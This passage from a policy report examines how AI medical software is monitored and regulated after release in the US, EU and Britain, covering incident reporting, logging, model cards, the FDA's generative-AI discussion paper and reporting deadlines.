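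They admit that "substantial" is vague and would rather companies reported too much than too little. The FDA could probably cope with the volume. If all of the roughly 1,500 authorised AI devices filed a report every quarter, they would add about 6,000 a year to the two million device reports it already receives. The reporting interval could also be shorter than three months. They chose that interval because they understood that the FDA updates its MAUDE database quarterly, but it does so monthly.

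The bigger problem is that a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge. Philips didn't know that a setting in its heart-monitoring service was wrong. At the Boston hospital where a thyroid reminder failed for 39 months, nobody realised that a new drug code had broken it. Quarterly reports would not have revealed either fault. They would be more useful if they also included results, such as how many of the patients with a predicted risk of 80% turned out to have the disease.

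### Independent investigation

Manufacturers usually investigate their own devices. After 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed, the company concluded that they had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and outsiders can't check that conclusion. Babic and colleagues suggest that an independent party investigate serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report on them.

Investigating before reporting seems a mistake, because the FDA would hear about a dangerous device only after the investigation had finished. The manufacturer could file a report at once, as current rules require, and the investigators could correct it later.

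A small team could probably handle the workload if it had the power to demand records from the manufacturer and the hospital. The 943 reports included 84 injuries and two deaths over 14 years, or about six a year. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025, and if the same share (9%) described injuries or deaths, that would be about 26 a year.

Such investigations wouldn't be quick. England's health safety investigator, which does this kind of work, expects to publish its findings on AI scribes in summer 2027. Investigators also can't examine an event that nobody reported, so they would help more with establishing causes than with discovering faults.

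### Software outside device law

The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) points out that the US has no national policy or governance structure for AI that isn't a medical device. Clinicians can now report errors in such software to ECRI, whose network accepts AI reports of all kinds, but reporting is voluntary.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, took a similar voluntary approach in September 2025. In guidance written with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, it advised hospitals to monitor their AI tools and to treat AI errors as patient safety events. It also encouraged them to share those events confidentially, for example through a patient safety organisation, with identifying details removed. Sharing would help with faults that several hospitals have each seen once. But hospitals can ignore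 the advice without losing their accreditation, and neither organisation has published evidence that hospitals which follow it find errors sooner.

A legal duty to report would be stronger, though perhaps less so than its supporters hope. In the federal review of patient harm, hospitals reported only five of the 15 recorded events that rules required them to report. A duty on vendors might work better, since a vendor hears from all its customers.

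Reports would also supply the evidence of harm that the health secretary needs before returning a non-device function to device status.

The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to confirm that decision support outside the device definition would be exempt from any new evaluation and monitoring standards. It argues that hospitals often build these tools for a particular problem and may need them for only about six months, and that extra requirements would delay them. This is a fair point about temporary reminders, but Practice Fusion's opioid alert ran for 33 months, and the Boston thyroid reminder was broken for even longer. A duty to report errors requires little work until an error occurs, so it could reasonably cover tools too short-lived to justify regular monitoring.

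### Required monitoring and retained logs

Monitoring is the only listed reform that has been shown to find faults users had missed. Graphs of alert counts revealed that a Boston hospital's lead-testing reminder had stopped for more than two years. At another hospital, a program that counted alerts detected that those about scan orders had dropped to zero, though no user had complained. These results come from single hospitals without a comparison group. They mostly concern alerts that stopped or multiplied, so they are much weaker evidence that monitoring catches bad advice when the number of alerts is normal.

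The evidence also comes from hospitals that chose to monitor. A hospital that monitors only because it is required to might produce charts that nobody reads, so the details of a requirement matter. The American Hospital Association proposes that standards for vendors include performance measures, thresholds that trigger further evaluation, and a duty to tell users how the product is performing. The amount of monitoring would depend on the risk, from occasional retesting to continuous surveillance.

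Manufacturers mostly oppose new requirements. According to MedTech Dive, the trade group AdvaMed told the FDA that existing quality rules already provide for surveillance after sale, and that "duplicative or prescriptive" additions could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may carry less risk and may not need monitoring.

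The history of decision support gives good reason to doubt the argument about locked models, because locking a model prevents only one cause of failure. The thyroid reminder broke although nobody had changed its rule, and Epic's first sepsis model had fixed weights when COVID-19 arrived.

The manufacturers have a stronger case when they say that one monitoring schedule can't suit every device. A stroke detector's results can be compared with a radiologist's report the same day, but the accuracy of a ten-year heart risk score can't be meaningfully measured every month. One group quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* suggested mandatory post-release studies for high-risk devices and lighter oversight for low-risk administrative ones.

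Keeping logs would help people work out what went wrong once they suspect a fault. A useful log would record what the software received, what it recommended, which version was running and what the clinician did. The Department of Veterans Affairs had no such record and couldn't tell which of its medical notes staff had written with a chat tool. In Boston, researchers had to restore backup tapes to find out why the lead-screening reminder had stopped.

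Deciding how long to keep the logs is the hard part. The EU's AI Act will require companies and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The lead reminder failed for 850 days and Philips's heart monitoring for two years, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months couldn't have traced the first patients affected. Longer storage costs money and creates another copy of private information that could leak or be disclosed in a lawsuit. But hospitals already keep patients' records for years, and a log can often point to an entry in the record instead of copying it.

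### Public information about models

In December 2023 the US government finalised a rule that requires vendors of certified health records software to disclose details of the predictive tools they supply. These disclosures, usually called "model cards", include how to use the tool, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintains it, according to Healthcare Dive. A hospital with many dialysis patients could check the card before switching on a sepsis alarm to see whether the developer had tested it on such patients.

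The model card requirements took effect at the start of 2025, and by the end of that year the government was proposing to remove them entirely. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), comes from ASTP/ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme. It would remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revise seven others, and removing the model card requirements is one of those revisions. According to Holland & Knight (2026), vendors could stop complying with them on the day the final rule is published, whereas some of the other changes would wait until January 2027.

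HTI-5 was still a proposal in late August 2026, so developers still had to provide model cards. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises them not to remove the feature before the rule is finalized.

The government justifies removing the model card requirement partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. It is true that nobody has shown that a model card led a hospital to discover an unsafe recommendation. But the rule had been in force for less than a year when the office proposed to remove it, which left little time to study its effects. Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability* describes the cards as among the only federal transparency safeguards for healthcare AI.

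Experience with the Epic sepsis model suggests that disclosure helps less than one might expect. Epic's customers could see the model's formula and accuracy figures, but about three years passed before an outside study showed that it was much less accurate than Epic had reported. A hospital can use a card to decide what to test for itself, but the card reports only what the developer measured, so it can't reveal an error that the developer made or never looked for. The current rule also limits access to certain users, so patients and outside researchers can't compare the cards of rival products. A public register would let them do so, at little extra cost to vendors who have already written the cards.

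### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

Developers usually test software on a representative sample of cases, but in a discussion paper of August 2026 the FDA doubted that any manageable sample could cover what generative AI might receive and produce (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency is therefore considering competence tests before sale, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, followed by checks once the product is in use. The amount of checking would depend on how independently the software acts and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone.

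Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the fullest public summary of the checks after release. One idea is periodic benchmarking, in which the manufacturer reruns a standard set of test cases on the product at intervals. This is a good way to catch a change in the AI itself. Many products will rely on a language model that another company owns and can update at any time. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls.

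A benchmark can't detect a change in the patients if the test cases stay the same. If a new virus made fever a poor sign of sepsis, the product would get the same score while its advice on the wards got worse. Even a sudden fault that the benchmark could detect would go unnoticed for about six weeks, on average, if the manufacturer ran the benchmark every three months.

Clinicians could also review a sample of the product's outputs. Because the sample comes from current patients, it can reveal problems that a fixed benchmark misses. How well this works depends on the size of the sample and on whether the reviewers recognise errors, which many doctors fail to do in simulations.

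#### Trading certainty before sale for monitoring afterwards

The most important question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before it goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it more thoroughly afterwards. Suppose a tool gives unsafe advice in 0.5% of cases. A test of 300 cases before sale has a 22% chance of containing no unsafe answers (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). After the tool goes on sale, doctors use it 10,000 times a month. If clinicians review 500 of the first month's answers and recognise every error, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only a quarter of the errors, the chance falls to 46%. About 50 patients receive unsafe advice in the first month, and about 50 more in each further month that the problem goes unnoticed.

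The manufacturer could get the same 500 reviews without exposing anyone by running the tool in hospitals for a month before sale without showing doctors its advice. The FDA's paper includes this option, called shadow deployment. It would delay the tool's benefits by a month, and it can't show whether doctors would trust the tool too much or misunderstand it. Collecting the reviews after sale therefore makes most sense when the tool is likely to help many people, its errors are mild, and the main uncertainty is how people will use it. It makes much less sense when the uncertainty is whether the answers are right, since shadow deployment can settle that.

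The trade also protects patients only if the FDA can act fast when monitoring finds a problem, but the agency hasn't ordered a device recall since 1992, and it often lacks the staff to review manufacturers' progress reports on the recalls they start themselves. Lenz, who advises device companies, notes that earlier FDA guidance already let companies fill some gaps in the evidence with data collected after sale, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Limiting release to a few hospitals would put fewer patients at risk while reviewers collected evidence.

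None of this is policy. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as a basis for discussion, not draft guidance, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal authority. Lenz thinks the ideas about monitoring after release may need it, while those about testing before sale seem to fit existing processes. Covington expects that formal policy could take several months to years. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later.

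### Who should be responsible

The FDA has asked the public about monitoring twice. In 2025 it requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and in August 2026 it published the paper on generative AI. Many respondents want AI to be monitored after release but would prefer not to do the monitoring themselves.

The American Hospital Association told the FDA in 2025 that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell", because hospitals can't see inside many AI systems and small or rural hospitals lack the staff to evaluate them. It suggested training, technical help and possibly grants for small and rural hospitals. The association sent the agency further recommendations on generative AI in October 2026, as AHA News (2026) reported in *AHA details recommendations to FDA*.

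Doctors' groups largely agree. The American College of Surgeons supported monitoring but said vendors, not surgeons, should do it. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the American Medical Association divided the work more evenly in a November 2026 brief, giving doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. It argued that doctors shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when so much of how the software is built and installed is outside their control. In its *White House AI Action Plan*, the association had also asked for limits on doctors' liability for AI errors.

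Manufacturers and other businesses want requirements in proportion to the risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by how independently a product acts and how much harm a mistake could do. But the Chamber warns that if a slightly higher risk rating brought much heavier requirements, companies would design products to stay just below the threshold instead of making them safer. It also asks the FDA to count the harm from sending people to hospital unnecessarily as well as from failing to send them. Both kinds of error occurred in the test of ChatGPT Health, which underrated the urgency of some emergencies and overrated that of many minor problems.

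Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA in 2025 that when an AI device goes wrong, patients experience extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed. The usual measures rarely capture these effects. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted patients to be told when AI is involved in their care and when a model changes. Telling them could also help detect unsafe recommendations, because a patient who knows that software helped choose a treatment can mention it in a complaint.

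The FDA's advisers haven't agreed either. At a meeting on generative AI, some argued that responsibility might lie with manufacturers or health systems, and some questioned whether the agency should be involved, since it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine (RAPS's *Generative AI*).

Vendors can't monitor their tools alone, because they don't know what happened to the patients. A vendor can see that its sepsis alarm fired half as often at every hospital after an update, but only the hospitals can tell it which patients had sepsis. To monitor accuracy, vendors need hospitals to send them patient outcomes, which takes some of the staff time hospitals say they don't have. Hospitals also control the local settings and data feeds that cause many faults. A sensible division would make the vendor responsible for comparing results across customers and warning all of them, and the hospital responsible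 for supplying outcomes and checking that the tool still runs.

Liability is harder to divide. Contracts for records software typically leave it all with the hospital, so a vendor has less to lose from a slow response. Making vendors pay a share of the damages would give them a stronger reason to look for faults, but also a reason not to record what they found. Shielding doctors from liability would remove one reason for them to check the software's advice, though this may matter less than it seems, because the doctors who missed errors in simulations had failed to notice them rather than ignored them.

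### Deadlines and duties in Europe and Britain

European and British manufacturers have less time to report harm than American ones:

| | Serious threat to public health | Death or unexpected serious decline | Other serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 working days, if urgent action is needed | 30 days | 30 days |
| European Union | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Great Britain, since 16 June 2025 | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |

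Britain's limit for other serious incidents had been 30 days. The new rules also require manufacturers to plan how they will collect safety data after release and to gather it actively instead of waiting for complaints. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to extend the 15-day limit to 30 days.

These deadlines start when the manufacturer learns of an incident, so they can't speed up the discovery of the fault. Britain's change brings a report to the regulator at most 15 days sooner. That is useful for software in hundreds of hospitals, but it would have made almost no difference to faults that ran for two or three years before anyone noticed. Shorter limits also need enforcement. Among reports with usable dates, American manufacturers file about 16% late, even with a 30-day limit. The MHRA could measure the effect of Britain's change by comparing reporting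 delays before and after June 2025.

One feature of European device law suits AI. Manufacturers must tell regulators about a statistically significant increase in incidents that don't individually require a report. To detect an increase, they need some idea of how often people use the product, which American reports don't include. The requirement still depends on somebody recognising the individual incidents.

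The EU's AI Act adds duties that deal more directly with the gaps in device reporting. Article 72 will require providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many AI medical devices, to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their life. Hospitals that use these systems will have to monitor them and tell the provider about risks. American groups are still debating roughly the same division of work. Article 73 covers serious incidents, but for medical devices it applies only to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. A model that consistently underrated the needs of one ethnic group might count as such a breach, even if no single patient could show an injury.

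The act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date these duties would start for AI in medical devices, and the EU has moved to postpone it to 2 August 2028. Neither date has arrived, so the duties can't yet have shortened any delay. The Commission has also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the act's direct requirements, to avoid regulating them twice.

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its regulator, the MHRA, had concerns from 2018 about Babylon's symptom checker, but several of the issues fell outside its remit, and a shorter deadline for manufacturers wouldn't have changed that. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules. The commission asked for evidence on how to keep AI safe after release and how to divide responsibility between regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and clinicians,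 and planned to make recommendations in 2026.
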